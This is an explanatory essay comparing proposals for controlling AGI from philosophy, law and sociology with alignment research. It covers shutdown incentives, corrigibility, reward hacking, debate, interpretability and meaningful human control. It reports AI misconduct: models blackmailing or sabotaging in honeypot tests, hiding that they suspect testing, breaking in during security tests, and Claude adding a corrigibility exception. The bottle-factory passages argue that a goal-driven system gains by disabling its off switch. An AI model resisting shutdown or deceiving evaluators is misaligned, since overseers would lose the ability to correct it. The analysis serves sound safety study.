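# Proposals for controlling AGI from philosophy, sociology, law and information science, compared with those of the alignment community

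## What is the control problem, and who works on it outside the alignment community?

The control problem is the problem of keeping an artificial intelligence (AI) system that may be more capable than its makers within limits that humans set and can change. Much of the writing on it comes from the alignment community, which consists of researchers who post on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, work on safety teams at AI laboratories or publish in the related machine-learning literature. Philosophers, sociologists, legal scholars and researchers in information science, management and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have also proposed answers. They mostly publish in their own journals and use their own vocabulary, often without reading the alignment researchers or each other.

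### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) contrasts it with narrow AI, which may be excellent at chess or arithmetic but useless at other tasks. An AGI would also be able to handle domains that were new to it.

Not everyone uses the term this way. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) review such definitions and argue that each rests on a judgment about which abilities are worth having. They have a point, and it matters for control, because software that did most of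 the world's office work could be very hard to withdraw even if it failed Wozniak's test.

Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The step from AGI to superintelligence matters less for control than one might expect. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that AGIs could copy themselves, and that copies of similar design might coordinate better than people do. They could then gain economic and political influence even if no single copy was smarter than a person. Other things equal, a machine that thought twice as fast as the people controlling it would outperform them on any intellectual task with a deadline.

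Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what some specified people or standards intend. Researchers have long disagreed about which people or standards those should be. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026), early work in AI safety (research on the failures and risks of capable systems) took alignment to mean that a system behaves as humans intend, and often expressed those intentions mathematically. Researchers in AI ethics, who work on fairness, accountability and present harms, ask whose intentions those are. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) reports that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

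Alignment and control are different properties, and an AI system can have one without the other. A misaligned system may be under control if it is kept in a sealed laboratory, while even a perfectly aligned system is not under control if nobody can switch it off.

### Why a capable system has reason to avoid shutdown

Suppose an AI system runs a bottle factory, and its only goal is to make as many bottles as possible. It estimates that it will make a million more bottles this year if it keeps running and none if the managers switch it off, and that there is a 10% chance they will. Its expected output is then 900,000 bottles. Disabling the switch would raise that to a million, so by the system's own measure, any way of disabling it that reduces output by less than 100,000 bottles is worthwhile.

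The calculation gives the same result if bottles are replaced with cancer cures or tax returns. It also doesn't require the system to fear death or dislike its managers.

Very different final goals make the same intermediate steps useful, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. Sotala and Yampolskiy trace the argument to Omohundro and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who derived it from standard microeconomics. Staying in operation, gaining resources and improving itself help a system achieve nearly any goal. A system that pursued these means efficiently might copy itself or break into other computers without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom added the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go together with any goal. If that is right, a system will not necessarily become kinder as it becomes more intelligent.

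Some writers have found this unconvincing. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Whitby, who argued that AGIs would have no particular motivation to act against people, and Jenkins, who thought a machine would do so only if someone had programmed it to value itself above humans. The bottle factory example is a fair answer to Jenkins, because the system's goal is to make bottles and its own operation matters only as a means to that goal.

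A stronger objection is to the premise that the system behaves like the rational agent of an economics textbook, weighing every action by its expected contribution to one goal. Omohundro also replied to this objection, arguing that an agent that breaks the axioms of rational choice has weaknesses that others can exploit, so a system that understood this and wanted to act efficiently would rewrite itself to be more rational. But this reply assumes that the system already wants to act efficiently, which is a good part of the conclusion. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves grant that the right design might partly work around these tendencies. Instrumental convergence is best read as a claim about what happens by default when someone builds a capable goal-pursuing system and does nothing special about shutdown.

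### From Wiener to the Alignment Forum

The worry about controlling thinking machines is about as old as the computer. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species.

Nine years later Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, explained in the journal *Science* why turning off the power might not work. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what its maker put in. His counterexample was checkers programs that learned from past games and could defeat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play.

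Wiener allowed that people might be able, in principle, to understand any machine they build, but if the machine acts faster than its operators can follow, they will understand it only after the damage is done. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because they cannot sense where their limbs are. An off switch is likewise no use to an operator who lacks the information to know when to press it.

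Wiener also gave a milder version of the bottle factory example. In his version, a factory programmed for maximum productivity bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine, trained on war games, that wins on points at the cost of national survival. He advised people to check, before starting a machine too fast to interrupt, that its goal is what people truly want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

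Wiener described two problems in that article. The first is giving the machine the wrong purpose, and most alignment research grew out of it. The second is whether the human overseer has the information and time to step in, which depends on people and organisations as much as on machines. Wiener also doubted that a machine could be both intelligent and obedient. In a passage on slavery, he wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and recalled that Greek philosopher slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters.

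Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints a 1965 passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

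As Gizmodo has noted, people who quote Good often omit that proviso, along with the paper's opening sentence, in which he claimed that human survival depends on building the machine soon. The proviso matters because a machine that will honestly explain how to control it is already under a fair degree of control, and Good did not solve the problem of how to achieve that initial control.

From 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote at length on how to build what he called friendly AI, and in 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Roytburg and Miller treat these two as the founders of AI safety. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to see preventing human extinction as a very high priority. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then turned the philosophical concern into engineering tasks, such as preventing reward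 hacking, in which a system scores well on its measure of success without doing what its designers wanted.

The community met on websites. According to a history on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson were the main writers of the group blog Overcoming Bias from November 2006, and in March 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts there to start LessWrong, a forum on "the art of human rationality". In October 2018 the LessWrong team opened the Alignment Forum for technical work, replacing an earlier forum built by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AGI risk.

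Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, explained that newcomers would start by posting on LessWrong. Forum members promote the contributions they like, and a writer who gets enough votes from members goes to the moderators as a candidate for membership. This process requires no degree, but it also gives no credit for earlier publications, so a sociologist with ten journal articles still has to write for the existing members.

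This arrangement lasted well into the field's growth. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), AI safety had workshops at the large machine-learning conferences but still no independent conference in 2021. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They found close networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and they warned of a monoculture. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes an insular community that grew up mainly outside universities, with its own terminology and canon. That paper is hostile to the community and also ties it to eugenics, but its description is credible without that accusation and fits Habryka's account of the Forum's design rather well.

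### The ethics conferences of 2018

AI ethics has different origins. Bo and colleagues trace it to long-standing research on how algorithms affect society, which gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. Roytburg and Miller add critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology as sources. Before the field had its own conferences, Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that research on moral decision-making by machines already had two communities, one concerned with AGI and the other with present-day applications. They left most of the second community's work out of their survey.

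In February 2018, eight months before the Alignment Forum opened, two new AI ethics conferences met within a few weeks of each other. The first was the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which two professional societies for computing and AI research held in New Orleans. Its organisers wanted philosophers, economists, sociologists, psychologists, lawyers and historians to take part. AIES's call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, listed fairness and the effects of AI on work, but also "value alignment", "human-level AI" and "controlling AI".

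The other conference met at New York University's law school on February 23 and 24, 2018, and its organisers expected more than 450 people. It grew out of four years of workshops on fairness in machine learning. It was then called FAT*, and has been called ACM FAccT (for fairness, accountability and transparency) since 2020. Its list of topics, which the organisers said was not exhaustive, ranged from discrimination to audits of algorithms but included nothing about systems more capable than their makers. The closest topic was the interpretability of machine-learning models, which safety researchers also study, for their own reasons.

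The two traditions also mean different things by "control". *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on the history of the idea, says that Wiener told the story of the sorcerer's apprentice from the point of view of a designer whose creation escapes. By the late 1960s, critics of technology had begun to worry about the designer instead. The essay gives the example of Jessica, a poor teenager whose old laptop has been taken over by intruders. Computer security was developed to protect armies and large organisations, and its remedies are too expensive and complicated for her. The problem in this example is that Jessica never had control, rather than that a machine escaped someone's control.

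The essay also criticises the alignment community. It argues that if we imagine an adversary that no mind can understand and no prison can hold, then by definition nothing can stop it, and debates about how to stop it become increasingly abstract. This is a recognisable caricature of much alignment work. It also shows why a sociologist and a safety engineer can agree that humans must stay in control of AI but on little else.

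### What counts as outside

An outside proposal is a proposal for controlling advanced AI made mainly in the journals and terms of another discipline. To apply that definition one can check three things about a piece of work:

- **Where the author works:** in a department of law, philosophy, sociology or the like, or in an AI laboratory or alignment organisation.
- **Where the work appears:** in the discipline's own journals and conferences, or on the forums and at machine-learning venues.
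- **What it cites:** mainly the discipline's literature, or mainly Yudkowsky, Bostrom and those who followed them.

The answers often agree. When they do not, the citations should count most, because a writer who builds mainly on Yudkowsky and Bostrom is taking part in their argument, regardless of the writer's institution. Bostrom himself shows why a rule is needed: he is a philosopher who published his paper on instrumental convergence in a philosophy journal, but he clearly belongs to the alignment community.

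The test cannot be used to measure the distance between the communities. If citations help decide who is outside, the finding that outsiders seldom cite the alignment literature follows partly from the definition. Measuring that distance requires sorting the communities some other way, as Roytburg and Miller did when they classified papers by keywords and then measured co-authorship.

Work crosses the boundary between the alignment community and other fields in both directions. AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, both concerned with threats to human survival, among the ethics conference's sponsors. The conference opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence. On the first full day, Ryan Carey presented *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a paper on systems that resist correction by their operators, which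 is a technical version of the bottle-factory problem. The next session covered bias in text classifiers.

Judging by its citations, Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey belongs to the alignment community, since it frequently cites Yudkowsky, Bostrom and LessWrong posts. Sotala worked at MIRI and Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville. But the survey appeared in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Ideas have also moved from forums into academic disciplines. For example, law-following AI, the proposal that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when instructed to, went from a forum to a law review.

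### Societal, external and internal measures

The most useful contribution of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey is its division of proposals into action by society, constraints placed around an AGI, and properties built into it.

Societal measures change what people and institutions do. The most detailed example is a treaty, proposed by Wilson, that would require states to regulate or temporarily prohibit AGI research, or another dangerous line of research, once a body of experts agreed that there was a "reasonable level of concern" about it. In the bottle factory, a societal measure would be a law against running such a system without a licence.

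External measures limit what the system can reach without changing the system itself. The standard example is confinement, in which keepers run the AGI in an environment that lets it affect the world only through channels they approve. The factory's system would have no network connection, and an engineer would check each order before it reached the machines.

Internal measures concern the system's goals. In value learning, designers build a system that learns what people value and adopts those values, instead of giving it a fixed list. A factory system built this way would learn that the owner wants the bottles to be profitable and wants to be able to stop production.

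The review states that the proposals it covers do not exclude one another, and some fit more than one class. Law-following AI, for example, takes its standard from society and builds obedience to that standard into the machine. The classes are still useful because each fails differently. A treaty fails if one country cheats, confinement fails if the keepers can be tricked into opening a channel, and value learning fails if the system learns the wrong thing and nobody notices.

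For the medium term, Sotala and Yampolskiy favour a mixture of approaches that includes regulation and confinement. For the long term, they find two internal approaches most promising, value learning and human-like designs. They argue that proposals to fit AGIs into existing law and markets would require strong enforcement, because some AGIs might never adopt cooperative values. Once AGIs had become powerful, humans and narrow AI could not supply that enforcement for long, so it would fall to other AGIs that were already trustworthy. On this view, such societal measures depend on solving the internal problem first.

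How widely the argument applies depends on how fast AGI takes off. The survey distinguishes a soft takeoff, in which AGIs outgrow humans slowly enough for people to keep adjusting, from a hard takeoff, in which an AGI gains effective control of the world within a few years or less. Institutions that learn from their mistakes need a soft takeoff. Even then, the survey predicts that power will eventually pass to the AGIs, so it does not treat time alone as enough to save the institutional approach.

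A lawyer or sociologist might answer that societies have always used courts, rivals and divided powers to govern people whose inner values nobody could verify. Sotala and Yampolskiy would reply that the incentives and threats behind such arrangements might fail against a party that had become vastly stronger than everyone else. They would add that most or nearly all AGIs must be safe, or something must stop the rest from doing serious harm. That requirement is also a problem for their own preference, value learning. Even a perfect method does nothing about developers who decline to use it, and getting them to use it is a job for society.

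## What do alignment forums and machine-learning venues propose?

Most of the alignment community's proposals are internal measures, which are meant to give an AI system the right goals or to reveal the goals it already has.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) compared the main groups' research agendas and found several recurring problems: how to specify the right goals, how to make a system keep them and accept correction, how to protect it from attackers, how to let it learn without fatal mistakes, and how to understand its decisions. The review also listed AGI's legal, economic, political and military consequences, which only the Future of Life Institute's agenda covered.

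Many of the experiments in that review used agents that played video games. Researchers now work mainly on large language models, which learn first to predict text and then to hold conversations and carry out tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for AGI, which they think someone could plausibly build by 2030. They prefer methods that developers can quickly add to current training, because there may be no time for anything else.

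### Learning goals from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, but the right reward is hard to specify. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles and crashed into obstacles instead of winning, because its reward did not quite match winning the race.

One response is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system observes an expert and infers the reward from what the expert seems to be trying to achieve. A program trained this way learned acrobatic helicopter flight from a human pilot and outperformed the pilot. But people make mistakes, and a system that observes a bad choice cannot tell whether the person wanted the bad result or caused it by mistake. Everitt and colleagues report that Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a system cannot infer anything about what people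 want from their actions without some assumption about how people err.

Comparing results demands less of people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes several answers to a request and human raters say which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

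The method trains a model to produce what raters endorse, and raters have biases. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher, for instance, partly because informative answers are often long and perhaps also because tired raters use length as a shortcut. Raters will also reward errors they miss, and they will miss more as the work gets harder.

Better raters would fix only part of the problem. Shah and colleagues distinguish specification gaming, in which the reward itself is flawed, from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues an unwanted goal once it meets situations unlike those in training. The boat is an example of specification gaming. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to detect because the system may have behaved perfectly throughout training.

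### Training on written principles

Raters' choices record what people prefer but not why. Constitutional AI starts instead from a written list of principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers against these principles, and developers train it on the revisions. In a further round of training, an AI model supplies the comparisons that human raters would otherwise make. Developers currently write the principles themselves, though some legal scholars would take them from the law.

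The most informative recent experiment on this approach comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of training carry over to situations that the training did not cover. The researchers measured misconduct with honeypots, fictional scenarios that give a model a goal and an unethical way of reaching it. The honeypots tested for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail scenario, the model reads in a company's emails that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair.

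Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethical obligations before declining. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

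Next they used conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. These were unlike the honeypots, where the model itself has to act. Yet this training also brought the rate to about 1%, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and gave the best result on a broader automated audit. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

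They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on invented stories of AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations.

These effects are large, and the difference between 15% and 3% is strong evidence that training a model on reasons teaches it something that examples of good conduct do not. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, in a remark that Simon Willison (2026) reposted, said the point of the blackmail exercise was to get results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers. Researchers can still use such honeypots to compare training methods, but the percentages do not estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

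The same study found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. So a developer who trains on the test can become unable to detect a problem without having solved it. Kutasov and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if part of its good conduct belonged to a character it was playing.

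Another Anthropic team was more pessimistic in December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that researchers who try many datasets can find some whose effects spread, while Lindsey described what often happens. For anyone planning to rely on such training for control, Lindsey's account deserves more weight. Anthropic had used the new methods on every model it released from Opus 4.5 to May 2026, but in August 2026 its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still attributed recent break-ins by its models during security tests partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

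Nobody can yet predict which training will generalize. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Until now, researchers have relied mostly on verbal arguments about this.

### Corrigibility

A corrigible system lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. As in the bottle factory example, a system that pursues a goal has reason to resist all three by default. Everitt and colleagues describe three ways to remove that reason.

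Designers can make the system indifferent to shutdown by changing its reward so that it expects the same score whether someone shuts it down or it keeps running. They can make it ignorant, so that it plans as though nobody will ever press the off switch and so has no reason to disable it. Or they can make it uncertain about what people want, so that it treats a person's decision to shut it down as information about what they want.

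One proposal is to keep an AI system uncertain about whether its actions will benefit its owner. Suppose a factory's system is considering an extra production run that it estimates has a 60% chance of earning the owner $100,000 and a 40% chance of losing the same amount. If the system disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected gain is $20,000. If it leaves the decision to an owner who knows the market, the owner will stop the run whenever it would lose money, and the expected gain rises to $60,000. The system therefore has a reason to keep the switch working even without an order to do so.

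But suppose the owner sometimes decides wrongly. Each percentage point of error costs $1,000, so at a 40% error rate the owner's judgment adds nothing, and above that rate the system does better by ignoring it. If the system were 95% sure that the run was a good idea, it would stop deferring once the owner's error rate passed 5%. In this example, the system accepts correction only while the owner is less likely than the system to be wrong.

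A shutdown button that works only when the machine agrees is a weak safeguard, which is troubling if the machine is more capable than its owner. Everitt and colleagues note a dispute over whether this condition is a feature or a bug, in which Ryan Carey considered it a bug. The condition could be useful if the person at the controls were incompetent, such as a toddler.

A system may also have started copies of itself on other machines, and these may keep running after the original accepts shutdown. Training language models to be corrigible can be difficult too. In an anecdote in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026), one attempt failed after Claude, which was helping to write the training documents, added an exception for changes a model finds abhorrent.

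### Scalable oversight

RLHF fails when people cannot tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight, which Google DeepMind calls amplified oversight, uses AI to help them judge the work. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it all, but if another AI system finds a suspicious clause, a lawyer can judge that clause quickly.

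The simplest version gives human raters a critique written by an AI model. According to Shah and colleagues, raters with this help found more bugs in code than raters without it. But the critique may also be wrong, and the rater may not be able to tell. Debate extends the idea by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers while a human judges. If one copy lies, the other can win by exposing the lie.

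The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to solve. The possible arguments about a question form a tree, with a branch for each reply. The tree is far too large for a judge to read, but the judge only has to follow the one path the debaters take, because good debaters choose their moves with the whole tree in mind. In the idealised version, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in a class called PSPACE, which is widely believed to contain problems much harder than those the judge could solve or check alone.

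Debate depends on lies being easier to refute than to defend, which may not be true. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many smaller ones, only one of which is false, without either debater knowing which. The honest debater can then only guess where the error is.

Experiments on debate have given mixed results. Many used a reading-comprehension test in which the judge could see only short quotations from the text. In two early studies with human debaters, debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. A later study found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. In another, training models specifically for debate raised the judges' accuracy by about 4%. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was not significantly better than having the judge, a weaker model, answer alone. The AI debaters were far weaker than today's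 best models, which might do better or might be better at misleading the judge.

Shah and colleagues recognise that people may come to over-rely on an AI assistant and accept whatever it says. They describe this as a problem in human-computer interaction and cite a good deal of that field's large literature. This is one of the clearer cases of an alignment plan borrowing from another discipline.

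### Interpretability

Interpretability research tries to work out from a language model's internal calculations why it does what it does. Nobody programs individual behaviours into a model the way programmers do with ordinary software. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed it to.

If interpretability research succeeded, overseers could check whether a model that passes every test is only pretending to be aligned, and whether its explanations match its real reasoning. In 2025 Shah and colleagues wrote that the research had not yet made such applications possible. The original ambition was to reverse-engineer models completely. *Reverse engineering*, part of Shallow Review's survey of technical safety work, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers were pursuing that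 line of work. Late in 2025 Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team was abandoning the goal of complete understanding in favour of methods it could test on present models. Lindsey has described a similar shift at Anthropic.

The more practical approach has produced a useful method for translating a model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, into English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy of the model writes a description of the numbers, and another tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so leaving important information out of the description lowers their reward.

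Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used this tool and found cases in which the model believed someone was testing it but did not say so. This partly provides the checks that Shah and colleagues had hoped for. However, the tool's training does not directly reward a description for being true, and the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods.

Such tools are becoming more necessary. Developers have been able to monitor models by reading the reasoning that models write before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

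### Testing for dangerous capabilities and conduct

Developers can also test what a model can do. Google DeepMind sets capability thresholds at which someone could cause severe harm, for example by attacking critical infrastructure, and links each threshold to scores on a set of tasks. If a model scores below the threshold, the developer argues that it needs no special safeguards; otherwise, a red team of testers tries to get past the safeguards. The team gets advantages that a real attacker might lack, such as full knowledge of the defences, to make up for the much greater effort a real attacker may put in. Developers also restrict and monitor models they do not trust, so that a misaligned one can do less damage.

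The results serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The easiest argument to make is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. In 2025 Shah and colleagues warned that this argument might soon stop working. A developer would then have to show that it would catch harmful actions in time, that training had given the model the intended goals, or that it understood the model well enough to certify its outputs. They thought the field was far from understanding models that well.

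Tests of conduct can mislead because a model that knows it is being tested may behave well for that reason. The audit of Opus 4.6 shows that even if a model doesn't mention the test, it may still know about it. Tests of ability mostly avoid this problem. A model can hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, but it cannot fake one it lacks.

### The model, the developer and the experiment

All these proposals focus on a trained model. Researchers change its training, examine its internals or test its behavior. People and institutions appear mainly as raters, judges, users and attackers.

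In these proposals, the developer nearly always controls the AI. Anthropic's *Alignment* page says its team's task is to develop and implement "the ideal persona for our AI assistant". Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent. A company that deliberately used its own AGI to seize power would fit neither definition. Shah and colleagues say that their categories are not exhaustive and that governance is "equally if not more important" than the technical work, but their paper leaves out both governance and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems. Everitt and colleagues had found much the same gap seven years earlier.

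The gap matters because success in alignment can make it worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) accept that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk that people will misuse aligned AGI. A system that reliably does what its controller wants is more useful to a malicious controller. They think alignment without this side effect is possible in principle, and that good governance is essential in the meantime.

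Finally, the community mostly judges a proposal by experiments on models. Where failures are easy to measure, this has made progress so fast that AI systems can now do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the study deliberately covered only failures with public benchmarks and set aside problems such as scalable oversight, where flawed human judgment could miss an automated researcher's errors.

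Experiments on today's models also provide little evidence about AGI unless future systems resemble them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025), a co-author of the Kutasov study, considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Shah and colleagues state that their plan depends on general capabilities not making large jumps when computing power and research effort grow gradually. They do not assume slow progress in calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, each step could be small enough to study and still arrive within weeks of the last, which would leave courts, regulators and legislatures very little time to respond.

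## What do philosophers mean by human control, and is it worth having over AGI?

Most alignment proposals assume that someone at the developer will control the system, and that this is good. Philosophers have questioned both assumptions. Their best-known account of control grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many states and campaigners agreed that such weapons must stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody had a detailed theory of what that meant.

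### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to build a theory of human control from whatever makes people responsible for their ordinary actions. They argued that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on contributes to the outcome but lacks the information to decide anything.

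Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic may see a reason to go out into the street and help someone in danger, but the phobia prevents them from acting on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people decide and act, and turn the two requirements into conditions on the machine.

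The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Whether a system meets this condition depends on how it would behave if things were different. One image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies very well, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so a husky in the snow would have fooled it. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking if the circumstances have never varied in relevant ways.

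The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them answerable for the system. The name comes from cases such as a drunk driver who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

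A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is guilty.

### An AI agent in a hospital storeroom

Suppose a hospital puts an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction) in charge of its supplies. The agent forecasts demand, places orders and moves stock between wards. For two years waste falls and no ward runs out of anything. Then a sedative becomes scarce nationally, and intensive care nurses start rationing it. Their recorded use falls from 200 vials a week to 100. The agent has learned to predict need from past use, so it halves the ward's allocation even though the ward is already short of the drug.

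The agent fails the tracking condition, and had been failing it for two years before anyone noticed. In normal weeks use and need rise and fall together, so no one could tell from the results which one the agent was following. The hospital should have asked at the start whether the agent would still send the drug if patients needed it but recorded use was low.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that how responsive a system must be depends on the setting. A service robot in healthcare, for example, should be more sensitive to a user's distress than one in a shop. They also say that designers can change the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that cannot handle cyclists may still be under control if it has its own lane. By the same logic, the hospital could leave the agent as it is and put a pharmacist in charge of scarce and emergency drugs.

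The agent fails the tracing condition. The engineers who built it know that it treats use as a sign of need, but they assume the hospital's staff will catch any mistakes. The chief pharmacist knows that patients' families will hold her responsible, but she believes the agent reads patients' medical records. Together they have all the understanding the condition requires, but no single person has both parts of it, so the agent is outside meaningful human control.

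Making the pharmacist sign a form accepting legal responsibility would not help, though training her might. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent an accident, not just someone to blame afterwards.

The account is less clear about whose reasons count. Suppose the hospital's director tells the agent to supply private patients first, and it does. Judging by the example of the unlawful attack, the agent is under control, because it follows the reasons of the person who deployed it. But the definition refers to the *relevant* moral reasons, and a patient on a public ward could fairly object that the director's reasons are not the relevant ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on the definition and still disagree about such a case, because deciding which reasons are relevant is itself a moral judgment.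 Their followers have also struggled with this question, and Veluwenkamp (2022) wrote *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* to resolve an ambiguity in the debate.

### When the system outreasons its overseers

If the agent were an AGI that understood medicine, supply chains and hospital politics better than anyone on the staff, it might meet the tracking condition rather well. The condition doesn't require people to reason better than the system, and a very capable agent would probably have noticed the rationing.

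The requirement that the system respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably" is hard to meet. The pharmacist could have exposed the old agent's flaw with one well-chosen question. To test the new one, she would need to think of the circumstances in which what it follows differs from what she cares about, and a system that finds new strategies will create circumstances she never thought of.

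Tracing has a more serious problem. Suppose the AGI averts a shortage by persuading a foreign manufacturer to switch production, and a clinic abroad runs out of insulin as a result. Nobody at the hospital knew that the system could do this. By the drunk-driver reasoning, the director is still to blame for deploying a system that nobody understood. But the condition was supposed to guarantee that somebody could have prevented the harm, and this only establishes whom to blame.

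The hospital could restore tracing by restricting the AGI to a list of suppliers and a fixed budget, because people can understand what a system may do within narrow limits even if they cannot follow its reasoning. Meaningful human control over a system that reasons better than people do then depends on confining it, and lasts only as long as the system cannot persuade people to lift the limits.

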